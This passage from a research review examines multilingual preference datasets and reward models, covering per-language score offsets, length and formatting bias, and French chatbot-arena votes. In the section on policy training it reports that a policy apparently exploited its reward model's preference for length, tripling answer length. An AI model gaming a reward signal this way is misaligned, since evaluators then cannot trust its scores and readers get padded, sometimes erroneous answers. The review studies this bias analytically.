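and subtracted it from every score in that language. Keeping the original scores and giving each language its own threshold has exactly the same effect.

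The correction, which subtracts each language's average score, reduced the gap in acceptance rates between the most and least favoured languages from 33.4 points to 11.6, averaged over models and categories. The average reduction per model and category was 60.9%. The correction worked best in Chat-Hard and Safety, where the gaps had been largest. Zhou and colleagues also report that it removed all variation between the languages' average scores, but subtracting the averages guarantees that result. They appear to have estimated and tested the offsets on the same answers, so the improvement on new text could be smaller.

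A constant can't correct for differences in how spread out the scores are. The standard deviation is 5.9 points in English and 4.7 in Persian, so even with equal averages, a high threshold would pass more English answers than Persian ones. A constant also can't correct for individual answers shifting by different amounts between languages. These shifts made up 18.8% of the variation left after the correction, ranging from 10.8% for BTRM to 25.3% for Skywork-Gemma. Some of the remaining 11.6-point gap in acceptance rates may be due to chance, because each rate is based on 100 answers and the gap is between the highest and lowest of 23 languages.

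Researchers have had to make similar corrections to other automatic scores. *XQ-MEval* (2026) found that machine translation metrics give different scores to equally good translations in different languages. Calibrating the metrics brought their ranking of translation systems slightly closer to the human ranking, raising the correlation from 45.05 to 46.81, where 100 is perfect.

*Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026) bases the reward for an answer on its similarity to a reference, which may be in another language. Texts with the same meaning get higher similarity scores in some language pairs than in others, so the method adjusts the scores for each pair using examples of matching and mismatched texts. Including mismatched texts lets the adjustment account for how well the score separates matching from mismatched texts in each language pair, which a single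 offset cannot do.

Per-language offsets also rely on identifying the language of a text, which can fail when the text mixes languages. Zhou and colleagues could treat every difference between averages as an error because they had the same answers in every language. A developer who estimated offsets from a chatbot's everyday answers couldn't assume this, because the chatbot might write worse answers in Greek than in English. Subtracting the difference would then hide the problem, and the filter would pass poor Greek answers as readily as good English ones.

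## How do the multilingual preference datasets compare?

A human baseline requires preference data from people who speak the language, and very little of this data is openly available in languages other than English. The five main collections differ in their participants, prompts and kinds of answers, so a difference between the French votes in one and the English votes in another is hard to interpret.

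The oldest dataset is OpenAssistant, whose 13,500 volunteers wrote both the prompts and the answers and then ranked one another's work (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, *OpenAssistant Conversations*, 2023). The later datasets use answers from language models. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, type any prompt they like, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported votes in more than 100 languages. The chipmaker Nvidia used paid annotators to build its dataset, about a fifth of which is in languages other than English (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025).

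Meta's Community Alignment comes from paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) explains its unusual way of producing the candidate answers. compar:IA is the French government's counterpart to Chatbot Arena, and the paper *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports on its first 16 months. Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) made the much smaller, Indonesian-only dataset in *IndoPref* because most existing multilingual data was translated from English.

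| Dataset | Size | Languages | Who chose | Prompts and answers | Judges per item | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 161,443 messages | 35, mostly English and Spanish | Volunteers | Volunteers wrote both | Usually 3 | Apache 2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena (January 2024) | About 240,000 votes | Over 100: English 77%, Chinese 5%, others under 2% each | Website visitors | Visitors' own prompts, model answers | 1 | Differs by release |
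| HelpSteer3, multilingual part | 8,063 pairs | 13: Chinese 30%, Korean, French and Spanish 10% each, Japanese 7%, eight others | Paid annotators | Chatbot users' prompts, model answers | 3 to 5, of which 3 count | CC BY 4.0 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 choices | 5: 66% in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi, the rest English | 3,603 paid annotators | Set prompts and annotators' own, model answers | 10 or more for 2,582 prompts | Open release |
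| compar:IA (February 2026) | Over 250,000 votes | French 89%, English 9% | Anonymous website visitors | Visitors' own prompts, model answers | 1 | Etalab 2.0, with limits on training |
| IndoPref | 4,099 pairs | Indonesian | Two groups of native speakers | Native speakers' prompts, model answers | 2 groups | Open release |

Chatbot Arena is so much larger than HelpSteer3's multilingual part that a small share of its votes can be more useful than a large share of HelpSteer3's multilingual pairs. A language with 1.5% of Chatbot Arena's votes has about 3,600 of them, while Korean's 10% of the HelpSteer3 pairs is about 840 and Indonesian's 2% is about 170.

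French has gained the most preference data. compar:IA holds 357,842 French prompts, and if its votes follow the same mix of languages, over 220,000 of them are on French conversations. Chatbot Arena had fewer than 5,000 French votes in January 2024. This is a fairer comparison than the one Termignon and colleagues make with LMSYS-Chat-1M, an earlier release from the Chatbot Arena team. That release is 1.5% French, but its million conversations include no votes, as Chiang and colleagues point out.

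Researchers can't use all of these French votes to train a reward model. The licence covers the whole dataset, but answers from proprietary models and some open ones are only for analysis and evaluation, such as measuring what French voters like.

### Who voted, and what they were told

OpenAssistant grew out of the English-speaking open-source machine learning community. Spanish is its second most common language because prominent figures in Spanish machine learning publicized the project. Of the 270 contributors who answered a survey, 89.1% were men, and the median age was 26. A small number of enthusiasts wrote a large share of the messages. A preference that appears in the Spanish rankings may therefore be much more typical of young men who follow technology news than of Spanish speakers in general.

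OpenAssistant also gave its volunteers guidelines on what makes a good answer. It told writers to be polite and friendly, use Markdown formatting for lists and tables, keep replies concise, and warn users about risky topics. It told rankers to penalize answers that lacked caveats, were hard to read because they lacked formatting, or obscured the information with superfluous detail. It also told rankers not to rank by length, although the page for writing answers had a progress bar meant to encourage longer ones. If a reward model learned from the Spanish rankings to favor caveats and tidy formatting, that bias may reflect OpenAssistant's guidelines rather than Spanish speakers' own preferences.

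The two arenas give voters no such rules, so their votes are more spontaneous, but it is unclear who cast them. compar:IA doesn't require an account or collect ages or occupations. Schools and universities use it widely, and a national digital-skills program was expected to bring in more than 1.5 million students during 2026. Science, technology and education account for 32% of its prompts. Termignon and colleagues also suspect that the way the government presents the site encourages questions about French language and culture. Differences between compar:IA's French votes and Chatbot Arena's English votes could therefore come from comparing students doing homework with hobbyists testing models, rather than from language.

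HelpSteer3 selected its annotators more strictly. Those who judged the multilingual part had to be fluent in the language they judged. They also had to explain each choice in 10 to 50 English words, so the people who judged Korean answers presumably read and write English well. Their taste in Korean prose may be closer to English norms than that of Koreans who rarely read English.

The number of judges per item also affects what the data can show. When one visitor votes on one conversation, a surprising choice could be a slip, a personal quirk or a taste most speakers share. OpenAssistant collected three rankings and merged them by a voting rule, which removes some of the noise. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts that at least 10 people judged, enough to show whether readers were unanimous or split. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of its comparisons, so researchers can check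 whether someone who picked the longer answer mentioned its detail.

IndoPref reports very high agreement between its two groups of annotators, with a Krippendorff's alpha (read like kappa) of 0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency. But Wiyono and colleagues caution that they had few annotators, from a narrow range of backgrounds, so high agreement doesn't make the annotators representative of Indonesian speakers.

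### Near-ties in HelpSteer3

HelpSteer3 seems the most suitable dataset for comparing languages, since a single project collected English and 13 other languages with the same rating scale. Annotators rated each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. In the general, science and code parts, ratings cluster around −2 and 2, meaning that one answer was clearly better. In the multilingual part, they cluster around 0, where "slightly better" votes for each side cancel out.

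People outside the English-speaking world may express milder preferences, but the difference could also come from how Nvidia collected the data. A company called Translated supplied the annotators for the multilingual part, while Scale AI supplied the others. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or not, to give stronger verdicts.

They also suggest that the prompts were easier. The multilingual prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by April 2023. Chatbots were weaker then, particularly outside English, so users may have kept their requests simple. The general and science prompts came from WildChat, which runs a year later. Two models are more likely to give equally good answers to an easy prompt.

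Other parts of the data give some support to each explanation. The code prompts also came from ShareGPT, but Scale AI's annotators gave strong preferences on them, which suggests that the vendor matters. Code may also be easier to judge decisively, because a program either works or doesn't. Nvidia's previous dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, used ShareGPT prompts too and has the same cluster around 0 even though it is entirely in English, so near-ties are unlikely to be specific to speakers of other languages.

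Wang and colleagues leave out pairs with an overall rating of 0 when they train reward models, so they probably discard a larger share of the multilingual pairs than of the English ones. Style is also most likely to decide the vote when the two answers are about equally good.

Filtering removes disagreement as well. Each pair had three to five annotators, and Nvidia kept the three ratings that were closest together, then dropped the pair if even those differed by more than 2 points. The remaining ratings agree closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.857 in the multilingual part and 0.896 in the general part. The weighting counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Some of that agreement comes from the filter, which removes careless ratings but also removes pairs on which careful readers had different tastes. Those pairs are useful for a human baseline.

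### Why the choice of candidate answers matters

People can only choose from the answers in front of them, so their choices show which of those answers they prefer, but not whether they wanted something else. Zhang, Milli and colleagues compare this to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit.

The Bradley-Terry formula implies the same limit, because any feature that both answers share cancels out. If both answers to a Korean prompt use the same level of formality, the annotator's choice carries no information about formality, and collecting more such pairs wouldn't help.

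To find out how much this matters for values, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, with four answers to each. The researchers prepared three of the answers to differ in values. For example, one might draw on religion and tradition, another on secular reasoning, and the third might fall in between. The fourth was an ordinary answer from the language model Llama 3.3 70B.

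In every country, people's preferred values varied widely. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, the models nearly always leaned towards secular values and towards self-expression, meaning individual autonomy rather than economic and physical security. Their answers matched the preferences of only 41% of the people surveyed.

Drawing several answers from such a model produces little variety. If a model wrote a traditional answer 4% of the time, the chance of getting at least one in four independent draws would be

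1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 15%

That is also the average rate Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured for traditional answers in sets of four, so in most sets someone who preferred a traditional answer could not choose one. The rate for answers that emphasize security was 30%.

Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes a second answer of the same kind less likely. This can be done by prompting one model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" in a single reply, so that each answer is generated with the earlier ones in its context. With this prompt, 60% of the sets included a traditional answer and 53% included one that emphasized security.

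They also tested whether the extra variety helps a model learn. They took the prompts from PRISM, an almost entirely English preference dataset about values, and had a judge based on GPT-4o pick the answer that best fitted a given value, such as tradition. They used these choices to steer or train two Llama models by four methods. With independently drawn answers, the fine-tuned models expressed the chosen value more strongly than the original models only about as often as chance would predict, even when the answers came from 21 different models. With negatively correlated answers from a single model, the fine-tuned models did so around 70 to 90% of the time.

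The judge was the same in every condition, so the differences in win rate came from the candidate answers. But that judge both labelled the training data and scored the results, so the win rates don't show that the trained models would satisfy people who hold traditional values.

Community Alignment applies the method to the opening prompt of every conversation. Three of the four answers come from negatively correlated sampling, and the fourth is an ordinary Llama answer. This makes the dataset well suited to learning about values, but it isn't designed for learning about style, because the sampling prompt asks for diverse values and not for different lengths, layouts or registers. A model that writes several answers in one reply may well format them all alike. A researcher interested in register could adapt the method, for instance by asking for Hindi answers that each use a different word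 for "you".

Independent sampling can also create a false difference between languages. The 21 models leaned less strongly towards secular and self-expression values in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and in Hindi some of them leaned towards tradition and security. Hindi voters in an ordinary arena would therefore see more traditional answers than English voters, and would vote for more of them even if their preferences were identical.

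### Translating preferences instead of collecting them

Votes from native speakers are slow and expensive to collect, so some developers reuse English data. The simplest way is to translate an English pair and keep its label, as Gureja and colleagues did for their test set. The drawback for training is that the labels still reflect English-speaking annotators' choices, including any preference they had for long answers.

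Okapi is a 2023 project covering 26 languages. According to *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2024), its developers translated English instructions into each language, had a language model answer them in that language, translated the answers back into English, and had ChatGPT rank the English versions. The answers were therefore original text in each language, but they were judged in English, without any native speakers.

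ChatGPT was supposed to judge how natural the answers were, as well as how correct and coherent, but it ranked its own English translations of them. An awkward Telugu sentence can become smooth in English, and two Japanese answers that differ only in politeness can have the same English translation. A reward model trained on such rankings has little chance to learn what makes an answer sound right in Telugu or Japanese.

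Okapi's models performed poorly, and multilingual models with no preference training, including Aya 23 8B, later outperformed them. Dang and colleagues suspect the cause was low-quality translated data, because translation leaves artifacts in the text and repeating the same material in every language makes the data less varied. But Aya 23 was also newer and stronger to begin with, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of translation.

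Professional translators' corrections to machine translations are another source of preferences, with the corrected version as the preferred answer and the raw one as the rejected answer. *CAPO* (2025) uses such pairs in eight languages, including Arabic, Turkish and Vietnamese, partly because several earlier multilingual preference datasets, including the one by Dang and colleagues, were never released. These preferences do come from people who know the language. But a corrected translation usually has about the same length and layout as the raw one, so a reward model can learn about errors and fluency from these pairs and very little about most of the style biases.

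### Making the translated answer lose

Dang and colleagues wanted to train a model in 23 languages without teaching it to write like a translation. Their method, from 2024, uses translated text mainly as an example of what to avoid:

1. They took about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT and translated them into 22 languages with NLLB, an open translation model.
2. Command, a language model that works mainly in English, answered the English prompts, and they translated its answers into the other languages.
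3. Command R+, a newer model with multilingual training, answered the translated prompts directly in each language.
4. A reward model from the company Cohere scored both answers, and the higher-scoring one became the preferred answer.

The translated answer was the rejected one in 91% of pairs, so a policy trained on them would learn to move away from translated wording.

It would also learn to move away from Command's answers. The rejected answer was usually both written by the weaker model and machine-translated, so the 91% can't be attributed to translation alone. Command's English answers needed no translation, so its loss rate in English offers a check. The closer that rate was to 91%, the less translation would explain the result.

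The data did help the policy. With 50,000 English pairs, the trained Aya model beat the original on 46.4% of prompts across the 23 languages and lost on 38.9%, with the rest tied. Spreading the same number of pairs over five languages raised its wins to 54.4% and cut its losses to 35.8%. These figures are for the better of two training methods, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Dang and colleagues didn't train a version on ordinary translated pairs, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from using translated answers as the rejected ones.

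The dataset would not work as a human baseline in any case, because a reward model made all the choices. Cohere's reward model agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on 87.3% of comparisons across the 23 languages, ranging from 84.4% in Turkish to 91.0% in Portuguese among the languages reported separately. The reward model is therefore a reasonable substitute for another automatic judge. But if both favored long answers in Turkish, they would agree with each other and the bias would carry over into the data.

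### Why a gap in votes may not be a gap in taste

Suppose that French and Korean readers have exactly the same taste for lists. Given two equally good answers, they choose the one with a list 60% of the time. In the French data, lists appear equally often in good and bad answers, so the list wins 60% of votes. In Korean, half of the answers with lists happen to come from a small model that writes poor Korean, and those win only 10% of the time. The overall share for lists in Korean is then

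0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%

A researcher who compared the two figures would conclude that Koreans dislike lists, and a reward model trained on the votes could learn to penalize them. The example is invented, but the same problem could arise in HelpSteer3, because its answers came from 17 models, some of them very small, and its multilingual annotators were told to penalize answers in the wrong language. A model that often slips into English will lose many votes in Korean, so its usual formatting will appear more often in the losing answers.

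Researchers can reduce the problem by controlling for which model wrote each answer, or by comparing languages within one part of one dataset. The French and Korean data in HelpSteer3 share a vendor, prompt source, model pool and instructions, so a gap between them is easier to interpret than a gap between either and English. compar:IA has English prompts as well as French ones, but it is a French government website, so many of the people writing in English are probably French. Community Alignment's set prompts also allow a good comparison where annotators in several countries judged similar answers.

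Using only part of a dataset leaves fewer votes. HelpSteer3 has a little over 800 pairs each for French and Korean. If voters in both languages chose the answer with some feature about half the time, chance could produce a gap of about 5 percentage points between them, using a 95% margin. Between Chinese and Indonesian, the margin is about 8 points. The margin grows when researchers exclude ties and the many pairs in which both answers or neither have the feature.

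## Do reward models favour long and formatted answers more in some languages?

Reward models trained on preferences from different languages can differ greatly in how much they favour long answers. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the English parts of HelpSteer3-Preference and another on its multilingual part, which covers 13 other languages. Length affected the English-trained model far more. But the test was entirely in English, so it doesn't show whether either model favours long answers more in some languages than in others, such as Korean and Spanish. There is little evidence on that question, although votes from France and India show what readers of some other languages choose.

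### Length in the HelpSteer3 votes

Annotators tended to prefer the longer answer in every part of the dataset, but this tendency was weakest in the multilingual part. Preferred answers there averaged 1,130 characters and rejected ones 1,091, a gap of 3.6%. In the English parts, the gap was 8.7% for general prompts, 10.6% for science and 19.4% for code. These gaps are small compared with the variation in length. For general prompts, the gap is 145 characters and the standard deviation is about 1,300.

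The multilingual figure probably understates how much those annotators liked long answers. Nvidia told them to penalise replies in the wrong language, and an English reply to a Chinese prompt usually has several times as many characters as a Chinese reply with the same content. These English replies raise the average length of the rejected answers, which hides some of the preference for length. The figure also pools all 13 languages. Chinese is the most common, but its replies contain fewer characters, so it affects the pooled averages less than its share of the data suggests.

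Some of the difference may come from the annotators' instructions. When two answers seemed tied, annotators were supposed to "slightly prefer the shorter one". Near-ties are more common in the multilingual part, so this rule would have favoured short answers more often there. The annotators who judged code had to check whether programs contained enough explanatory comments, which make an answer longer.

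Annotators also gave a short reason for each choice. In the multilingual part, 21.7% of the reasons used a word about length or detail, compared with 31.3% for general prompts and 38.0% for code. But the multilingual reasons were about a third shorter than the general ones and also mentioned correctness and clarity less often, so the lower percentage is only weak evidence that length mattered less to the annotators who wrote them.

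### Setting a plain correct answer against a long wrong one

A reward model trained on these votes might learn to reward length itself, or the useful content that longer answers often contain. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a test that separates the two. It has 1,327 English prompts about general knowledge, safety, maths and code, each with a right and a wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote nearly all of the answers, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising the style of a stronger chatbot. For the general-knowledge prompts, GPT-4o inserted factual errors into correct answers, and people then checked both versions.

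Each answer comes in three styles. The first is GPT-4o's usual style, which is detailed and uses markdown, the symbols that produce headings, bold type and lists. The second is the same detailed answer in plain text, and the third is a concise summary.

In one of the paper's examples, a little extra text outweighs an error. The reward model URM gives 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the sentence wrong but lowers the score by only 0.01. Adding seven words about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong sentence raises its score to 4.66, above the correct answer's.

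Pairing the three versions of the right answer with the three versions of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The benchmark classes three as normal, where both answers have the same style; three as easy, where the right answer is more detailed or more formatted; and three as hard, where the wrong answer is. A reward model unaffected by style would do equally well on all nine. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average in 2024, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones, where random guessing would score 50%.

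The length gap between the concise right answers and the detailed wrong ones varies by subject. They average 40 and 406 tokens for general-knowledge prompts, and 503 and 623 for code. Formatting also adds length. The wrong answers to safety prompts average 183 tokens in plain text and 438 with markdown, so a reward model that prefers the markdown version may be responding to its length as well as its layout.

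### The English-trained model was more easily swayed

Wang and colleagues built both classifier reward models from the same language model, Llama 3.3 70B, and ran them on RM-Bench. These are the shares of comparisons in which each one scored the right answer higher:

| Right answer | Wrong answer | English-trained | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Concise | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Concise | Detailed | 59.8% | 78.3% |
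| Concise | Detailed with markdown | 54.9% | 76.7% |
| Detailed | Detailed | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Detailed | Detailed with markdown | 75.8% | 79.8% |

Making the wrong answer detailed lowered the English-trained model's accuracy by 24.8 points and the multilingual model's by 6.4. The multilingual model's smaller response to length doesn't come from a weaker ability to recognise correct answers, because the two models were almost equally accurate when both answers were concise.

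The English-trained model did better on easy comparisons (92.1% to 86.5%) because its preference for detail helped whenever the right answer was the more detailed one. It also did better on JudgeBench (73.7% to 69.4%), a test of difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. So the multilingual model was less influenced by style, but it wasn't better at judging answers in general.

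The gap between English and multilingual training was smaller for generative reward models, which Wang and colleagues trained from a different base model, one that reasons before it answers. On hard comparisons, the version trained on English data scored 72.1% and the multilingual version 75.1%, a gap of 3 points compared with 8.9 for the classifiers. Writing out a critique may help a generative model catch errors that a classifier misses, but the different base model could also explain the smaller gap.

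### Is language the cause?

As well as language, the two training sets differ in size, subject matter, prompts and annotation company. Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on single parts of the data and on older datasets, always starting from Llama 3.3 70B, and those results help to narrow down the cause. A large difference between easy and hard accuracy means that style sways the model strongly:

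| Training data | Pairs | Preferred answers longer by | Easy | Hard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | 8,063 | 3.6% | 86.5% | 80.0% | 6.5 |
| HelpSteer3, science | 4,918 | 10.6% | 90.6% | 70.1% | 20.5 |
| HelpSteer3, general | 18,638 | 8.7% | 90.4% | 67.5% | 22.9 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | Not reported | 91.0% | 64.5% | 26.5 |
| HelpSteer3, code | 8,857 | 19.4% | 94.0% | 52.2% | 41.8 |

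Reward models trained on the parts of HelpSteer3 with larger length gaps tend to be more biased. The code part has the largest gap and produced the most biased model. The science, general and code parts are all in English, so training data can make one reward model twice as sensitive to style as another without any change of language.

HelpSteer2-Preference is a useful control because it is entirely in English but resembles the multilingual part in size, prompt source and near-ties. The reward model trained on it was still about four times as sensitive to style as the multilingual one, so easy prompts, near-ties or a small dataset alone are unlikely to explain why the multilingual model is less sensitive to style.

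The remaining explanations include real differences in taste between speakers of different languages, the habits of the annotators that the company Translated hired, and the penalty for replying in the wrong language. A reward model could learn from that penalty that long answers often lose, because many of the longest answers to Chinese or Korean prompts would be in English. To separate these explanations, Translated would need to collect English votes under the same rules.

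Adding the multilingual pairs to the English ones barely helped. A reward model trained on all of HelpSteer3 scored 71.9% on hard comparisons, compared with 71.1% for one trained on the English parts combined. Adding a minority of non-English pairs to a large English dataset probably won't cancel its length bias.

### From a preference for length to a policy that writes at length

Wang and colleagues then used the reward models to train policies, each starting from Llama 3.3 70B. For every prompt, the policy wrote four answers, and training made an answer more likely if it scored above the average of the other three. For comparison, they trained a third policy with an older English reward model built on HelpSteer2 data.

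The main test was Arena Hard, a set of 500 demanding English prompts on which an LLM judge compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model. They also measured length on two other English benchmarks, MT Bench and WildBench:

| Reward model used in training | Training steps | Arena Hard score | Average length on Arena Hard | Change in length across the three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
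| None (starting policy) | – | 62.4 | 3,020 characters | – |
| Multilingual | 90 | 69.8 | 2,946 characters | −5% to 0% |
| Older English | 100 | 80.7 | 3,558 characters | +10% to +26% |
| English | 430 | 87.0 | 10,203 characters | +238% to +279% |

The preferred answers in the English data were 9 to 19% longer than the rejected ones. The policy's answers grew to more than three times their previous length, far longer than the typical answer the reward model had seen (about 1,700 to 2,100 characters). Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy exploited the reward model's preference for length.

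Training only lightly penalised drift from the original model (β = 0.01), so even a small, steady reward for length could move the policy far from that model.

Training time probably contributed too. The policy with the English reward model trained for nearly five times as many steps as the one with the multilingual reward model, although its lower learning rate made each step smaller. The policy with the older English reward model is a fairer comparison, because it used the same learning rate as the multilingual one and a similar number of steps. Its answers grew by 10 to 26%, while answers from the policy with the multilingual reward model stayed about the same length or shrank slightly.

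This older reward model was also more sensitive to style than the new English one, scoring only 48.0% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, but the policy trained with it lengthened its answers far less. The length of a policy's answers therefore depends on the prompts and the amount of training as well as the reward model's bias, as measured on a benchmark.

The policies also trained on different prompts, because each used the prompts from its own reward model's data. The multilingual reward model's policy trained mainly on non-English prompts but was tested in English. Its Korean answers could have become longer even though its English ones didn't.

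Liu, Yao and colleagues provide some independent evidence that the bias carries over from reward models to policies. They compared four policies whose reward models were trained on different datasets. Policies whose reward models did better on RM-Bench's hard general-knowledge comparisons lost less of their Arena Hard score when it was adjusted for length and markdown. Four policies are too few to estimate the strength of the relationship, and all the tests were in English.

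### Are the longer answers better?

The policy with the longest answers had the highest score on all three benchmarks, and its 87.0 on Arena Hard beat GPT-4o's 79.3. If judges and readers value the extra detail, the English reward model's preference for long answers may be partly justified. But an LLM judge can also have a length bias, and would then favour the same long answers that the reward model had encouraged. Arena Hard has a score adjusted for length and markdown, which would show how much of the lead depends on them.

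The other policies suggest that most of the improvement did not require longer answers. The older English reward model raised the score from 62.4 to 80.7 while making answers 18% longer. The new one added another 6.3 points, with answers nearly three times as long. The multilingual reward model raised the score by 7.4 points with slightly shorter answers, so longer answers can't explain that gain.

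Wang and colleagues defend the long answers, arguing that readers can skip what they don't need more easily than they can ask for what is missing, and that beginners benefit most. Their example is a request for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music with letters. The starting policy wrote a tune and explained it briefly. After training with the English reward model, the policy added an introduction to the notation, a line-by-line explanation, a list of software and five composing tips.

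Some of the added explanation is wrong. For example, the answer says that an apostrophe raises a note by a semitone, but in ABC notation it raises it by an octave. It also calls the last note a whole note, although the tune's settings make it a half note. The detail is supposed to help beginners most, but they are the least able to spot these mistakes. One example can't show how common such errors are, but it does show that a longer answer isn't always more useful.

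### Bold type and headings don't follow the same pattern

Reward models do not seem to simply copy the formatting gaps in their training data. When both answers were detailed, adding markdown to the wrong one lowered the multilingual model's result by 4.0 points and the English-trained model's by 7.5, even though the multilingual data had larger gaps for bold phrases and headings. Its preferred answers had 76.5% more bold phrases than rejected ones, compared with 43 to 65% in the English parts, and 263% more headings, compared with 120 to 193%. Only list items had a smaller gap (6.9%, compared with 14 to 32%).

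The percentages exaggerate the difference between the datasets. Preferred answers in the multilingual part had about 1.3 more bold phrases than rejected ones, compared with 1.1 to 1.3 more in the English parts. Headings were rare everywhere, so a small absolute difference produces a large percentage. Length probably accounts for some of the English-trained model's 7.5-point loss, because RM-Bench's formatted answers are also longer than its plain ones.

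The results for the trained policies are also mixed. On Arena Hard, training with the multilingual reward model raised the policy's headings per answer from 0.6 to 1.3 but reduced its use of bold type and list items. Training with the other reward model raised headings from 0.6 to 9.0 and bold phrases from 5.5 to 20.1.

These votes are an imperfect human baseline for formatting in any language, because annotators had instructions to generally prefer answers that paragraphs, lists or tables made more readable. A strong preference for formatting could therefore reflect those instructions rather than the annotators' own preferences.

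### Measuring the bias in the other language

A direct test would be to translate RM-Bench into several languages and run the same reward model on all of them. If detailed wrong answers lowered an English-trained model's accuracy by 25 points in both English and Japanese, its length preference would be the same in both languages. A drop of only 5 points in Japanese would mean that the preference had barely transferred. The test should also allow for a bias against long answers, since Fein and colleagues found that most of the reward models they tested penalised padding in maths.

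The length ratio of detailed to concise answers should stay the same in translation, since absolute lengths differ between languages. *HOMURA* (2026), a paper on fitting translations into a time limit, uses linguists' estimates that the same content takes about 19% more syllables in German than in Mandarin, and about 49% more in Spanish.

Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Lost in Translation*. They translated pairs of answers about pictures and charts into 24 languages and asked 22 judges, all able to read images as well as text, to choose the better answer. In one example, a judge correctly rejected an English answer describing an inscription that wasn't in the picture. In French, the same judge chose that answer and praised it as more detailed. The researchers also measured how often judges chose a longer but wrong answer, but they report only one average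 per judge, so the figures don't show whether the French example is typical.

They did compare languages for position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. It was stronger outside English in all three families of judges they compared, and about twice as strong in two of them (31.2 compared with 15.8 for InternVL-3.5). This shows that one judge can have the same bias to different degrees in different languages, although position bias does not concern length or formatting.

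Answer length also affects comparisons between languages that aren't designed to measure length bias. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) used an LLM judge to measure how much safety training reduces a model's quality in each language. The disparity between languages shrank by roughly 30% when the analysis kept only pairs of answers with similar lengths. Length therefore accounted for part of the disparity, though the judge may have been responding to useful detail in the longer answers.

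### What French voters choose

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, estimated a human baseline for French from 137,293 votes on compar:IA, the French government's chatbot arena. They left out ties and measured only the text on the voter's screen at the time of the vote.

To separate style from the quality of the models, Zilinskas and colleagues added style terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

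log-odds that A beats B = strength of A's model − strength of B's model + Σ (style effect × style difference)

The strength terms capture how often each of the 116 models wins in general. The style terms then measure what a difference in, say, bold type adds when the strengths are held constant. One unit of difference is a standard deviation across all the votes. This table shows how much one unit raises the odds of winning:

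| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language features too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (could be chance) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

These effects are modest. If two models are equally strong, an 11% increase in the odds raises one model's chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%, and the length effect raises it from 50% to 52.0%.

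The estimates shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. A long answer usually has more headings, lists and bold type than a short one, so an analysis of lists alone attributes to lists some of the effect of length, headings and bold type. A reward model study that measured only list preference in French would have the same problem.

Vocabulary variety has the largest effect in the full analysis. Zilinskas and colleagues measured it as the share of different words in each 50-word stretch, which barely depends on answer length. The effect remained when they removed common function words or capitalised words such as names. The effect may reflect richer writing, but answers with more specific information also use more varied words.

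The length effect was much larger among short answers. One standard deviation of extra length raised the odds by 44.6% when answers were shorter than the median of about 690 tokens, and by 6.3% when they were longer. French voters seem to want a reasonably full answer but care much less about length beyond that. A reward model whose score rose steadily with length would match their preferences on short answers but give too much weight to length in long ones.

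In the full analysis, bold type raised the odds by 15.8% when people voted after one question, but by 3.1% after a longer conversation. Voters may rely less on layout once they have seen more of what each model can do. But people chose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may also have differed in other ways.

Researchers could compare a reward model with this baseline by fitting the same formula to its rankings of the same French answers. A reward model's rankings are more consistent than the choices of thousands of strangers, which makes all the estimated effects look larger. It would therefore be safer to compare ratios, such as the effect of length divided by the gap between a strong and a weak chatbot.

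We can't yet tell from the French figures whether French speakers like bold type more than English speakers do. The Chatbot Arena team ran a similar analysis of its own votes in 2024 but scaled the style differences in another way, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable.

### Does removing style make the ranking more accurate?

If voters' liking for bold type and length were pure bias, removing its influence should bring the ranking of models closer to the results of tests that don't involve votes. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this by comparing three rankings from the same votes with seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. One ranking was raw, one was adjusted for formatting, and one was adjusted for all the measured features.

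The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, and models that used a lot of formatting generally fell. On compar:IA's public leaderboard, which adjusts for length and formatting, GPT-5.3 rises from 47th to 1st, and Mistral Medium falls from 2nd to 28th.

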